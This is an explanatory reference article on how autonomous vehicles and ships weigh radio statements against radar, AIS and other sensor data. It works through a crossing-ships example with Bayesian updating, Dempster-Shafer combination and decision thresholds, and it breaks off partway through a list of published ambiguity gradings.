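# Conflicts between what an autonomous agent is told and what its sensors show

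## What it means for speech and sensors to conflict

An autonomous agent, such as a self-steering ship, aircraft, car or robot, learns about its surroundings from its sensors and from what others, such as a ship's officer or an air traffic controller, tell it. A cross-modal conflict arises when a statement and a sensor reading concern the same thing at the same time and cannot both be true. The agent then has to work out which one is wrong and decide whether to act, ask or wait, often within minutes.

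Suppose an autonomous cargo ship, the agent, detects another ship crossing towards it from the port side, 3 nautical miles away. The compass direction to the other ship stays the same while the gap closes at 18 knots, so the two are on course to collide in 10 minutes. The international collision rules (COLREGs), as published by the US ocean agency NOAA in *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*, require the ship that has the other on its starboard side to keep out of the way. Here that is the other ship, so the agent must hold its course and speed. The other ship's officer says by radio that she will turn to starboard and pass astern of the agent. Two minutes later, the ships are 2.4 nautical miles apart and the agent's radar shows no turn.

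The officer may have changed her mind, or she may have already started the turn and the agent's tracking software has not caught up. The call may also have come from a third ship. To tell these apart, the agent needs to know how the officer's intention became the text it received, and how the other ship's movement became the line on its display.

### The speech channel

The speech channel covers everything from what a speaker believes to what the agent takes the words to mean. It can fail at the start, because the officer may have misjudged the traffic around her or may be lying.

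A speaker may choose the wrong words. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 324 (M+F) Amendment 2* (2022), a guidance note on ships' radio and AIS, mentions a collision in fog in which a caller with poor English asked for a port-to-port passing but meant starboard-to-starboard. The radio link can also cut off a word or bury it in noise, and a voice on an open channel doesn't prove which ship is calling. In another of the agency's cases, a ship's crew agreed how to pass with someone aboard the wrong vessel.

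On an autonomous ship, speech-recognition software then turns the sound into text, and may get it wrong. Finally, the agent has to work out which ship "I" refers to, whose stern the officer means, and, because she gave no time, by when she means to act.

A message that went wrong at any of these links looks just like a good one when it arrives. Calling again helps only partly, because the answer travels through the same links. CHIRP, a confidential reporting programme, warns that using the radio to avoid a collision can itself add doubt, misunderstanding and delay.

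### The sensor channel

The sensor channel is everything between the world and the agent's estimate of it. In the example it starts with radar, which sends out radio waves and listens for the echo. The echo's delay gives the distance and the rotating antenna's position gives the direction, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Section 5. Surveillance Systems*, which also lists how air traffic radar goes wrong. Unusual layers of air bend the beam and fill the screen with false blips. Heavy rain hides whatever is behind it. Small craft return weak echoes. A filter that removes stationary clutter can also remove an aircraft flying at the filter's "blind" speed. Marine radar works on the same principle but has a different mix of faults.

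Software then joins the echoes into a track, which is an estimate of one object's position, course and speed over time. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes Kalman filtering as the usual kind of method. The software predicts the object's next position, compares it with the new measurement and corrects the estimate by some fraction of the difference. This smooths out noise, but it also means that a ship that has just begun to turn can appear for a while to be going straight.

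The agent uses the track to compute the closest point of approach, the smallest distance the two craft will reach if neither changes course or speed. If r is the other ship's position relative to the agent and v is its relative velocity, the time to closest approach is t = −(r·v)/|v|², and the distance at that moment is |r + vt|. When the bearing is steady, v points opposite to r, so the distance is zero and the time is 3 miles divided by 18 knots. *COLREG* (2026), the current edition of the rules, therefore gives the rule of thumb that risk of collision exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change.

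Finally, the agent has to decide whether the track belongs to the ship whose officer called, a step that is easy to forget. If it doesn't, even an accurate track will seem to contradict an honest promise.

### Reports that arrive as data

Ships and aircraft also broadcast who and where they are. Ships use AIS (Automatic Identification System), which sends their identity, position, course and speed over VHF radio. Aircraft use ADS-B. Equipment on board works out the aircraft's position, typically from satellites, and transmits it to ground stations and other aircraft, according to the FAA's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Operations* (2025).

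AIS data reach the agent's computer through the sensor channel, but they are the other ship's reports about itself. According to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, a radar plot relies only on what a ship's own radar has measured, whereas faulty input aboard one ship can put misleading AIS data on everyone else's screens. Where a display combines AIS and radar and the two seem to match, it merges them into one target and gives priority to the AIS figures. An agent that takes its data from such a display might therefore check the officer's promise against data from her own ship's transmitter and mistake this for a radar check.

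Some AIS fields are typed in by hand, which makes them even more like speech. The Maritime Safety Committee's *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use of shipborne automatic identification systems* (2026), a proposal by European states and shipping bodies to the International Maritime Organization, reports that only 37% of 2,115 arrivals at Rotterdam used the port's standard code in the destination field. The others used more than 30 different entries. A destination that doesn't match a ship's track is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond typing habits.

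AIS is still useful for checking speech. A position from a satellite receiver doesn't depend on the officer's intentions or her English, so it will often expose a mistaken or dishonest call. The two sources are more independent than two statements by the same person would be, but they are not fully independent. The U.S. Coast Guard warns that a VHF voice radio can delay AIS position updates while it transmits, and that the AIS display gives no sign of the delay. An agent that calls the other ship to ask about the turn may be looking at old AIS data while it transmits.

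Katz and colleagues write that an aircraft's collision-avoidance system must validate another aircraft's ADS-B broadcasts, which report that aircraft's own position, before using them. It does this by interrogating the other aircraft's transponder, a radio that replies automatically. The delay in the reply gives a measured distance to compare with the broadcast position. This doesn't independently check altitude, because the altitude in the reply is also the other aircraft's own figure.

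### Claims about a state, an intention or an instruction

Here, a claim is a statement by another party about how things are, what that party will do, or what the agent should do. How soon the agent can check a claim depends on which of these it is about.

"My course is 090" describes a present state, so the agent can immediately compare it with the radar track, allowing for the radar's error. Radar cannot check every present state. "I have you in sight" describes what the speaker sees, and the agent can at most use its sensors to establish whether fog or a headland made that unlikely.

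When the officer says "I will pass astern", the statement describes an intention, so no sensor reading can contradict it until some time has passed. Suppose both ships make 12.7 knots and cross at right angles, which gives a closing speed of 18 knots. If the other ship turned 30 degrees to starboard at once, the bearing would shift by about 5 degrees in the first 2 minutes, and the ships would pass about 0.8 miles apart. If the turn took effect only after a minute, the bearing would shift by little more than 2 degrees in the same 2 minutes, which measurement noise might hide. An apparently unchanged bearing after 2 minutes is therefore evidence against the promise but does not refute it.

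The COLREGs make the test sharper by requiring the ship that gives way to act early and substantially, and to make any change of course large enough for another vessel to notice by eye or radar. An honest officer who follows the rules should therefore make a turn that the agent can see. But if she is merely slow, she can still be able to keep her promise a long time after making it. In the same geometry, a 30-degree turn made after 5 minutes would still take her astern, at about 0.4 miles. If the agent waited until her words were provably false, it would use up the room it needs to escape. SuperyachtNews' *Back to basics* reports that the practical advice to mariners is to assume the other ship has not taken an agreed action until they see it happening.

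An intention can also fail without any fault in how it was communicated. The officer meant what she said and the agent understood her, but then the steering gear jammed.

An instruction such as "Descend" is neither true nor false, but an agent can check what would happen if it obeyed. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry, does a similar calculation to choose its own advice. As Katz and colleagues describe it, the software projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a five-second delay for the pilot to respond, and picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap at closest approach. An agent could run the same projection on an order it has just received. Most instructions also imply that something is true, for instance that the air below is clear, and the agent can check that right away.

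### Ambiguity, silence and quarrelling sensors

At the two-minute mark the agent has an ambiguity, not yet a conflict in the strict sense, because delay, noise, mishearing or mistaken identity might still explain the mismatch. An agent that declares a conflict too soon will start looking for a dishonest speaker or a faulty radar when it only needed another minute of data. An ambiguity still calls for caution, because *COLREG* requires a ship to treat the risk of collision as real if there is any doubt whether it exists.

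A missing message differs from a conflicting one. If the officer had never called, the radar would still have shown a ship that had not turned, but there would have been no claim for it to contradict. Missing data are just as easy to misread. Some vessels carry no AIS, and a master may switch it off, so a ship can be present without an AIS signal. The FAA describes a cockpit service, TIS, that sends traffic positions from ground radar to aircraft. Its display reads "No Traffic" both when no other aircraft meets its criteria and when the last data are more than 12 seconds old.

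Two sensors can also disagree with each other. Arnaoot (2025), in *Navigating the Uncharted Waters*, considers an autonomous ship whose satellite position differs from the one given by its inertial system, which works out position from the ship's own accelerations and rotations. He proposes that the ship use the satellite position while the two are close, and otherwise use whichever fits better with the last known position and with how a ship can physically move. That would catch a sudden jump but looks weaker against slow errors. Arnaoot cites inertial drift of 0.1 to 1 nautical mile per hour, and even the fastest drift in that range, about 30 metres a minute, is too slow for a test of physical plausibility to flag.

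More readings usually help resolve disagreements between sensors. In *Different Types of Conflicting Knowledge in AmI Environments*, a paper on sensor-filled homes and workplaces, Homola and Patkos (2014) suggest taking repeated and redundant readings and cleaning them up statistically. Repetition helps less with speech, since an officer who repeats a false promise five times adds very little information. The paper also conjectures, without testing it, that settling conflicts among sensor readings first will prevent some higher-level conflicts in the agents' pictures of the situation and in their goals. For the ship, this means checking the radar against a camera or a second radar before using it to contradict the officer. UK guidance in *MGN 379 (M+F) Amendment 1* already asks human watchkeepers to do something similar by cross-checking position fixes with other methods, including non-electronic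 ones.

### Why no fixed rule of trust is enough

The agent can go wrong in two opposite ways. It can believe false words, hold its course and lose the room it needed. Or it can dismiss true words, and that is not the safe option it may seem. If the officer really is turning to pass astern and the agent slows down, it may end up in the water she meant to use. If it turns to port, it turns towards her. (The COLREGs tell a power-driven ship in the agent's position to avoid turning to port for a ship on its port side, if circumstances allow.)

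In a true conflict, the claim and the reading cannot both be right, so at least one channel is wrong. Let a be the share of true conflicts in which speech is wrong and b the share in which the sensor is wrong, so that a + b is at least 1. An agent that always believes speech errs in a share a of these conflicts, and one that always believes the sensor errs in a share b. A fixed rule, such as always believing the radar, therefore avoids error only if the channel it favours is never wrong in a conflict, and both channels can fail in many ways.

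Fixed weights do not help either. If the radar's answer to "is she turning?" counts three times as much as the officer's, the agent always believes the radar, just as it does under the first rule. A time limit, such as believing the promise for three minutes and the radar after that, does change which source the agent believes, but it will be too short for a slow tanker and too long for a fast ferry.

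Aircraft designers face a related trade-off between missing real threats and raising false alarms. TCAS applies if-then rules to straight-line projections of each aircraft's path. Katz and colleagues report that it issues many nuisance alerts in dense traffic, which engineers have found hard to reduce without losing safety. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a weighted set of possible positions for the other aircraft instead of a single best estimate, which improves its performance. That result concerns uncertain sensors, not unreliable speakers, but the same approach applies to the crossing ships. The agent can reduce both errors only by using evidence about the specific case: whether the caller gave a position that matches the track, whether rain is hiding the target, how quickly a ship of that size can turn, and how long ago the caller said she would turn.

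## Theory: working out which channel is wrong

To check an officer's words against a radar track, an agent has to predict from them what the track should show by a given time. It also has to confirm that the officer is speaking from the ship it is tracking. Then it can compare the track with the prediction, allow for sensor noise, and revise the probability of each explanation for a mismatch. The ship example uses invented probabilities to show the arithmetic.

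### From a promise to a prediction

"I will turn to starboard and pass astern" doesn't specify the angle or time of the turn, so the agent has to assume both. Suppose it expects a turn of 30 degrees. With the same speeds and courses as before, the bearing shifts by 4.7 degrees in the first 2 minutes if the ship turns at once, and by 2.3 degrees if it waits a minute. By minute 4, the shifts are more than 13 degrees and nearly 10 degrees, respectively.

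These predictions diverge over time, which gives the agent its deadline. Even a turn that starts at the 2-minute mark shifts the bearing by more than 6 degrees by minute 4. If the bearing is still steady then, either she has barely begun to turn or she has not begun at all, unless the radar is faulty.

Radar noise makes the comparison less certain. If the radar's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance of measuring a shift x when the true shift is p is proportional to exp(−(x − p)²/2σ²). Suppose σ is 1.5 degrees and the agent measures a shift of 0.5 degrees after 2 minutes. Compared with the case where she never turned, that reading is about a fiftieth as probable if she turned at once and about half as probable if she turned after a minute. So it nearly rules out a prompt turn but is only weak evidence against one made a minute late.

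To simplify the calculation, the agent can reduce the reading to a yes or no and record "no turn seen" whenever the shift is below 2.5 degrees. A ship that holds her course will then produce "no turn seen" 95% of the time. For officers who keep their promises, the probability of "no turn seen" depends on how promptly they act. If 65% turn at once, 20% after a minute and 15% only after the 2 minutes are up, it is 0.65 × 0.07 + 0.20 × 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.95, or about 0.30. Even a perfect radar could not get this below 0.15, because 15% of these officers have not turned yet.

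### Updating the explanations

Before it looks at the radar, the agent assigns a probability of 0.85 to the officer keeping her promise, 0.10 to her not keeping it, and 0.05 to the message having come from another ship. The chance of seeing no turn in the first 2 minutes is 0.30 if she is going to keep her promise and 0.95 under either of the other two explanations.

Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each explanation by the chance of what the radar showed if that explanation were true. That gives 0.255, 0.095 and 0.0475. Dividing each by their total, 0.3975, makes them add up to 1. For the next 2 minutes, the chances of seeing no turn under the three explanations are 0.20, 0.95 and 0.95. The chance for an honest officer is lower this time because more honest officers will have turned by then, and their turns will have shifted the bearing further.

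| Explanation | Before the radar check | After 2 minutes with no turn | After 4 minutes with no turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| She will keep the promise | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| She will not keep it | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| The message came from another ship | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

After 2 minutes, the honest promise is still the best explanation, even though the radar seems to contradict it. After 4 minutes, with the ships 1.8 miles apart and 6 minutes from collision, its probability has fallen to about one in four. How low it must fall before the agent acts depends on the downsides of acting and of waiting.

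The odds of a broken promise against a wrong ship stay at two to one throughout, because both explanations predict the same steady track. To tell them apart, the agent needs other evidence, such as a third ship turning to starboard soon after the call. Suppose the chance of seeing this is 0.6 if that ship made the call and 0.05 otherwise. One more update then changes the three probabilities to 0.07, 0.13 and 0.79.

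The 0.95 for the wrong ship is probably too high, because the COLREGs require the crossing ship to give way whether or not its officer called. Lowering it to 0.80 gives probabilities of 0.29, 0.52 and 0.18 after 4 minutes, so the broken promise is still the most likely explanation.

More seriously, the list contains no lasting radar fault, though the tracking software may have attached the track to the wrong echo. If the agent moves 0.02 of probability from the honest promise to this explanation, and assumes the same 0.95 chance that the radar shows no turn, the explanation's probability climbs to 0.09 after 4 minutes. If the explanation starts at zero, it stays there whatever happens, because Bayes' rule only multiplies the starting probability. An agent whose designers left sensor faults off the list will therefore blame the speaker for them.

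### Whose voice it is

The human brain has a similar matching problem when it sees a flash and hears a bang and has to decide whether they belong together. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, built a model that works out the probability of a common source along with the location of each signal. Let p be the prior probability that the two signals share a source, L₁ the probability of the two readings if they do, and L₂ their probability if they do not. Then

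P(same source | readings) = pL₁ / (pL₁ + (1 − p)L₂).

When the two readings have a common source, the best estimate of its location combines them, giving more weight to the more precise one. Otherwise, each reading should be treated separately. It is usually uncertain which case applies, so the model combines the two answers according to the probability of each case.

To test the model, Körding and colleagues showed 19 people a brief light, a brief tone or both, each at one of five positions from left to right, and asked where each came from. The further apart the light and the tone were, the less the light pulled the perceived position of the tone. With four adjustable numbers, the model explained 97% of the variance in the averaged responses. When fitted to individual subjects, a version that always merged the signals did far worse than one that never merged them.

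On average, the fitted values made vision accurate to about 2 degrees and hearing to about 9, with a prior probability of 0.28 that the light and tone had a common source. With these values and the light straight ahead, a tone heard 5 degrees away raises that probability to about 0.37. A tone heard 20 degrees away lowers it to about 0.14, and one heard 30 degrees away lowers it to about 0.03.

A radio voice usually doesn't show where it comes from, so the agent has to compare other things, such as the name, place or course the caller gave, but the structure of the problem is the same. An agent that always merges what it hears with what it tracks would attribute a third ship's honest promise to the ship it is tracking and wrongly conclude that the tracked ship's officer had lied. *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* gives a similar example,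 in which a hunter aims at a bird by watching a branch move. If the wind moved the branch, using it makes the aim worse.

People do not always behave like this model. *Task-uninformative visual stimuli improve auditory spatial discrimination in humans* reports a listening task in which visual shapes improved people's performance but did not help a similar ideal-observer model. This is evidence against the model as a description of human hearing, but it matters less to an engineer, who can use the formula even if people don't follow it.

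### Treating a human report as a measurement

Robotics researchers, including Nisar Ahmed, have combined human reports with sensor data by modelling the person as another noisy sensor. A function gives the probability that a person would use a particular phrase in each possible situation. The phrase can be vague, because the function only has to represent how often people use it in each situation.

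Suppose the caller says she is "three miles off your port bow". The ship that the agent is tracking was 3 miles away when the call came, and the only other candidate was 5 miles away. If people say "three miles" 60% of the time when the distance is 3 miles and 5% of the time when it is 5, the probability that the call came from the other ship drops from 0.05 to less than 0.005. A few ordinary words can therefore be strong evidence of which ship called, if someone has measured how people use them.

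The function also has to reflect why the speaker said what she did. Shafer illustrates this with an old puzzle in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*. A prisoner named Art knows that the authorities will execute one of three men (himself, Bob or Carl) and thinks each equally likely. The guard may not tell Art his own fate, but agrees to name someone who will go free, and names Carl. If Art just crosses Carl off, his own chance of execution rises from one third to one half. By the same reasoning, it would have risen just as much if the guard had named Bob, so it would rise whichever man he named, which is absurd. Art should reason from the fact that the guard *said* Carl. If the guard picks at random whenever he could name either man, Art's chance stays at one third.

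The agent should likewise reason from the fact that the officer said she would pass astern. Suppose 70% of ships in her position turn. Officers who will turn make the promise 90% of the time, and officers who will not turn make it 40% of the time. Her promise then raises the probability of a turn from 0.70 to 0.84. But if officers make the promise almost by reflex, so that 80% of those who will not turn make it too, the probability rises only to 0.72.

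### Belief functions and Zadeh's doctors

A designer often has no idea what an unreliable officer would say or do. Dempster-Shafer theory, also called the theory of belief functions, handles this by letting evidence support a set of possibilities without dividing the support among them. In Shafer's standard example, a witness named Betty tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. If witnesses like Betty have been reliable 90% of the time, her word justifies a 90% degree of belief that the tree fell. The theory assigns the other 10% to "fell or didn't fall" rather than to "didn't fall", because an unreliable witness may still be right.

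Belief functions leave out evidence for which nobody has specified a probability, so they can miss differences that a Bayesian has to account for. *Belief in Belief Functions* (Laskey, 2013) gives two examples that lead to identical belief functions but different Bayesian probabilities.

Applied to the ships, the theory might give the officer's promise a weight of 0.85 on "turn" and leave 0.15 on "either". Say the radar puts 0.70 on "no turn" and leaves 0.30 on "either". Dempster's rule multiplies each weight from one source by each weight from the other and assigns the product to whatever the two have in common. That gives 0.255 to "turn", 0.105 to "no turn" and 0.045 to "either". The remaining 0.595 comes from pairing "turn" with "no turn", which have nothing in common. The rule discards this part and rescales the rest to add up to 1, giving about 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. In symbols,

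m(X) = (1/(1 − K)) Σ m₁(A)m₂(B),

where the sum covers all pairs A and B whose overlap is exactly X, and K is the total weight of the pairs that do not overlap, here 0.595.

Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist at Berkeley, attacked this rescaling in 1979. R Project's *Zadeh Example* sets out his case. One doctor gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour. A second doctor gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. Their only shared diagnosis is the tumour, with a combined weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 and divides by 0.0001, which gives the tumour a probability of 1, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

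An agent could make the same mistake. If its radar gave 0.99 to "holding course" and 0.01 to "stopping", and the officer's message gave 0.99 to "turning" and 0.01 to "stopping", it would conclude that the ship is certainly stopping. Changing the 0.99 and 0.01 doesn't help, because, as Dezert, Tchamova and Han note in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, the answer is the same whatever probabilities the doctors give their preferred diagnoses.

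One reply is that the example is badly modelled. Each doctor gives exactly zero to the other's diagnosis, so they are working from different lists of diseases. R Project credits R. Haenni with arguing in 2005 that the modelling causes more of the trouble than the rule does. Its own reworking assumes that at least one doctor is right, not that both are. Under this assumption, "meningitis or concussion" gets 0.98 and the tumour has a plausibility of only about 0.02. *DSmT*, a paper that promotes a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified problem and left the original unsolved.

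The objection is mathematically fair, but for someone designing an agent, the zeros seem to be the real mistake. If each doctor instead gives 0.98 to the diagnosis they favour and 0.01 to each of the other two, the same rule gives meningitis and concussion about 0.497 each and the tumour about 0.005. Ordinary probability fails on the original figures too, since an agent that starts with the three diseases equally likely and multiplies the doctors' probabilities as independent evidence also becomes certain of a tumour.

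Designers can also discount each source for unreliability before combining them. If each doctor is reliable 90% of the time, 10% of each doctor's weight moves to "any of the three". After combination, the tumour gets about 0.01 and the other two diseases about 0.47 each. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects to applying the discount only after the rule has produced a strange answer. The agent can meet that objection by setting the discount in advance, but then it needs a record of how reliable the source has been.

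Zadeh's own, more radical position was that some sources cannot be combined. *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013) uses a table with one row per individual and one column per source, and allows combination only if the two entries in every row could both be true. If one source puts two thirds of the individuals in group 1 and the other puts only one third there, at least a third of the rows must clash, so the sources cannot be combined. *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Yen, 2013) responds with a different table model, in which the weights are conditional, and argues that Zadeh's restriction does not affect Dempster's rule in that model. Zadeh's restriction would stop an agent from combining radio calls with radar in many of the cases where it most needs an answer.

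Dezert and colleagues used a circuit simulation to argue against Dempster's rule. They set the currents through three lamps to match one doctor's probabilities (here 0.9 and 0.1), did the same for the other doctor, and then switched on both halves of the circuit together. The combined currents split 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. This is weak evidence against the rule, because currents add, so two equally strong halves were bound to produce an average. Averaging also has a serious fault as a way to combine evidence. If two independent doctors both give meningitis a probability of 0.9, the average stays at 0.9, when their agreement should raise it.

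Other rules keep the conflict or redistribute it. In the version of the example that uses 0.9 and 0.1, the conflict K is 0.99. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* gives the results for Smets' rule and Yager's rule. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* gives them for Yager's rule and for Dubois and Prade's rule.

| Rule | What happens to the conflicting 0.99 | Result |
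|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Discard it and rescale | Tumour 1 |
| Smets | Keep it separate as conflict | Tumour 0.01, conflict 0.99 |
| Yager | Move it to "any of the three" | Tumour 0.01, any of the three 0.99 |
| Dubois and Prade | Move each clash to "one or the other" | Meningitis or concussion 0.81, meningitis or tumour 0.09, concussion or tumour 0.09, tumour 0.01 |

The agent can learn from any of the alternatives that something is badly wrong, but not which doctor to believe. It can get the same warning from Dempster's rule if it records K before discarding the conflict. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts that users should check K, but adds that no theory establishes in advance when to trust the result.

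### Two sensors and another car's word

*Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019), from the University of Oldenburg, presents a method that doesn't use probabilities. In its example, car A has an obstacle ahead and plans to move into the left lane, where car B is approaching from behind. A's radar indicates that B is fast, but its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, indicates that B is slow.

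A labels every piece of information with its source and sorts the pieces into internally consistent groups. One group contains the radar reading and another the lidar reading, and each describes a set of possible worlds. A then looks for a plan that works in all of these worlds. If A can accept staying in its lane until B has passed, that plan works, and A doesn't need to find out which sensor is wrong.

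But suppose A wants to change lanes behind B if B is fast and ahead of B if B is slow. No single plan suits both cases, so A needs more information. B reports that it is fast. A trusts B more than its own sensors, discards the worlds in which B is slow, and plans to change lanes after B has passed.

This example assumes a ranking of sources, which may be a stronger assumption than A needs. Suppose the radar and the lidar are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, and A starts with even odds. The radar multiplies the odds that B is fast by 9 and the lidar divides them by 9, so only B's report shifts the odds, even if B is less reliable than either sensor. If B is right 70% of the time, A ends up 70% sure that B is fast. The logical method would treat it as settled that B is fast, because it accepts or rejects each source as a whole.

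This is riskier when B reports an intention. In another example from Damm and colleagues, B says it will not slow down, and A discards every world in which B slows down. If B then brakes, A has already ruled out a possibility it needed to consider, much as an agent does when it gives an explanation zero probability.

The method's advantage is that A can explain its decision. To find out why it believes something, A adds the opposite to its information and uses a logic solver to find a small set of statements that cannot all be true together. The labels on those statements show which sources the belief rests on. On the ship, such labels could show that the belief "she has turned" rests only on the officer's call.

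### When agreement means little

The calculations so far treat the sources' errors as independent. When two sources share a weakness, their agreement can be much weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose the agent has two displays, each right 90% of the time about whether a ship has turned, and it starts with even odds. One display shows a turn, which raises the odds to 9 to 1. If the second display is independent and also shows a turn, the odds rise to 81 to 1, a probability of nearly 0.99. But if the second display copies the first 90% of the time, perhaps because both draw on the same AIS transmitter, the chance that both show a turn is 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.891 when the ship has turned and 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.091 when it has not. The odds are then about 9.8 to 1, so the second display raises the probability only from 0.90 to 0.91.

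A rare common-mode error can be just as damaging when many sources agree. Suppose three sources are each right 90% of the time and are independent except for a 1% chance of a fault that makes them all show a turn whatever the ship does. If all three show a turn, the odds that the ship is turning are about 67 to 1, compared with 729 to 1 if the sources were fully independent. With ten sources, the odds fall to about 36 to 1. Without the fault, ten sources would all agree only about 35% of the time, so when they do, the shared fault becomes a better explanation.

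Dempster's rule has the same problem as Bayes' rule. Shafer makes independence the essential condition for using it, along with the absence of any systematic bias in how the sources' messages interact. The agent therefore has to trace where each source gets its data before it counts sources. For instance, an officer who reads from a faulty instrument may repeat over the radio the same error that her ship's AIS is broadcasting.

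### Error rates for speakers

All of these methods require an estimate of the speaker's reliability, and their results depend heavily on it. In the ship example, suppose the agent initially gives the promise a probability of 0.97, with 0.02 for a broken promise and 0.01 for the wrong ship. After 4 minutes without a turn, it still gives the promise 0.68. If it starts at 0.60, with 0.35 for a broken promise and 0.05 for the wrong ship, the same radar evidence brings it down to 0.09.

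The published examples mostly assume the figure. Zadeh's example uses imaginary doctors, and Damm and colleagues simply state that car A trusts car B. Körding and colleagues could estimate their numbers from data because they presented the same 35 combinations of light and sound to their subjects and recorded the responses. This method is difficult to apply to promises by ships' officers, which are not made under such controlled conditions.

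A calibrated rate of 0.85 would mean that about 85 of every 100 comparable promises turn out to be true. To estimate the rate, someone would have to pair recorded calls with what the ships did afterwards. Even 100 such pairs would only give the rate to within about 0.07 either way, at 95% confidence. If broken promises stay twice as common as wrong ships, that uncertainty alone would put the chance of an honest promise after 4 minutes between about 0.19 and 0.43.

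It also isn't obvious which promises are comparable. Shafer pools past evidence that he had similar reason to believe, even if it concerned different matters, so he can rate Betty's reliability without having heard another report of a fallen tree. Pooling gives the agent more cases, but a rate drawn mainly from ferry officers in clear weather may be wrong for a tanker in fog. One overall rate also doesn't separate broken promises from speech-recognition errors and misidentified callers. Engineers can test the software on recordings, but they need the ships' later tracks to find out who kept a promise.

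More recording would not fill the gaps in the tracks. When an agent doubts a promise and turns away early, the other ship may no longer need to turn. Nobody then learns whether its officer would have kept the promise, so the tracks provide the least data on the promises that looked most doubtful.

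## Theory: grading ambiguity and choosing to act, ask or wait

After 4 minutes without a turn, the agent puts the probability that the other ship will not turn at about 0.73, taking into account both the broken promise and the message from another ship. The agent's response should depend on the possible harm and the time left as well as on the strength of the mismatch. A probability of 0.4 is alarming when the ships are 3 minutes from collision but much less so when they have 20 minutes left, and it is more serious if the other vessel is a passenger ferry than if it is an empty barge. A single alarm level, such as turning away whenever the probability rises above 0.5, would ignore these differences.

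### What two more minutes cost

The standard way to set such a threshold comes from decision theory. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied it to LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut estimates the probability that a user reading a message wants to schedule a meeting, then opens the calendar, asks the user, or does nothing. To set the threshold between acting and not acting, Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes (the software acts or doesn't, and the user wanted it to or didn't) and finds the probability at which both choices have the same expected value. The software should act when its estimate is above that probability.

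The same method works for the ships. The costs and risks here are invented to illustrate it. Turning away now costs the agent 5 units in delay and fuel, and a collision costs 1,000. Suppose the agent instead holds its course for 2 more minutes while it asks the officer what she is doing. If she turns, holding course has cost nothing. If she doesn't, the agent has to turn away after all, which costs 5, and the late start adds a chance q that the manoeuvre fails. With p as the probability that she will not turn, the expected cost of holding course is p(5 + 1000q). The agent should turn now if that is more than 5, which means

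p > 5 / (5 + 1000q).

At minute 2, p is 0.36. If q is 0.002, the threshold is 0.71, so the agent asks. By minute 4, p is 0.73, and q might be 0.01 because there is less room. That lowers the threshold to 0.33, so the agent turns.

| Situation | p | q | Cost of a collision | Threshold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 2 | 0.36 | 0.002 | 1,000 | 0.71 | Ask |
| Minute 4 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.33 | Turn |
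| Minute 4, rain has hidden the other ship since minute 2 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.33 | Turn |
| Minute 2, the other ship is a ferry | 0.36 | 0.002 | 10,000 | 0.20 | Turn |

In the rain example, the agent has learned nothing new in 2 minutes, but turning is now narrowly the better choice because it has less room. An alarm with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would not go off in either this example or the ferry one.

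The least certain input is q, which depends on how the agent's ship handles, but a rough estimate is enough. Asking is better at minute 2 if q is below about 0.009, and turning is better at minute 4 if q is above about 0.002.

The formula slightly underestimates the expected loss from waiting because it assumes that the agent will know the truth after 2 minutes. The agent may then turn away from a ship that was about to turn, or mistake noise for a turn. With the radar error rates used earlier, these mistakes raise the expected loss from holding course at minute 2 from 2.5 to about 3.3, which is still less than 5.

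### Four grades of mismatch

The grading below is this reference's own synthesis, not a published standard. A query is a routine question the agent asks while continuing its current plan. Escalation means treating the mismatch as an emergency and, without waiting for agreement, taking protective action, raising an alert or handing over to someone with authority.

| Grade | Situation | Response |
|---|---|---|
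| Consistent | The claim and the reading agree, within their errors | Carry on and keep checking |
| Explainable mismatch | Delay, noise, mishearing or mistaken identity could still explain the difference, and there is time to find out | Keep the plan, collect more data, set a deadline, and query if the answer could change the plan |
| Established conflict with time to ask | The ordinary explanations have become very unlikely, but waiting for an answer still costs less than acting | Query, check an independent source, stop relying on the disputed claim, and prepare to act |
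| Established or possible conflict without time to ask | Waiting for an answer costs more than acting | Escalate |

The threshold formula determines where the last grade begins. At minute 2, the crossing ships are an explainable mismatch. At minute 4, a late turn and a wrong ship together still account for about half of the probability, so the agent hasn't established a conflict. But it no longer has time to ask, so it skips the third grade and escalates.

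In an example of the third grade, a ship on a collision course is still 8 miles away, nearly 27 minutes from impact at the same closing speed. Its officer says "My course is 090", but two separate radars have tracked it on 060 for the past 5 minutes. Something is definitely wrong, and the agent has time to find out what.

Some confirmed conflicts do little harm. If an officer says the ship is bound for Antwerp but its AIS gives Rotterdam, the agent can usually log the difference and carry on.

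### Published gradings

D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025), in *ADEPTS*, a framework from Meta for what AI agents should be able to do for their users, give five tiers of "disambiguation":

1. The agent recognises tasks that are impossible for its type of body.
2. It recognises tasks that its inputs and available actions rule out.
3. It notices that an instruction lacks information, as "book a flight" does.
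4. It questions the user until the goal is complete.
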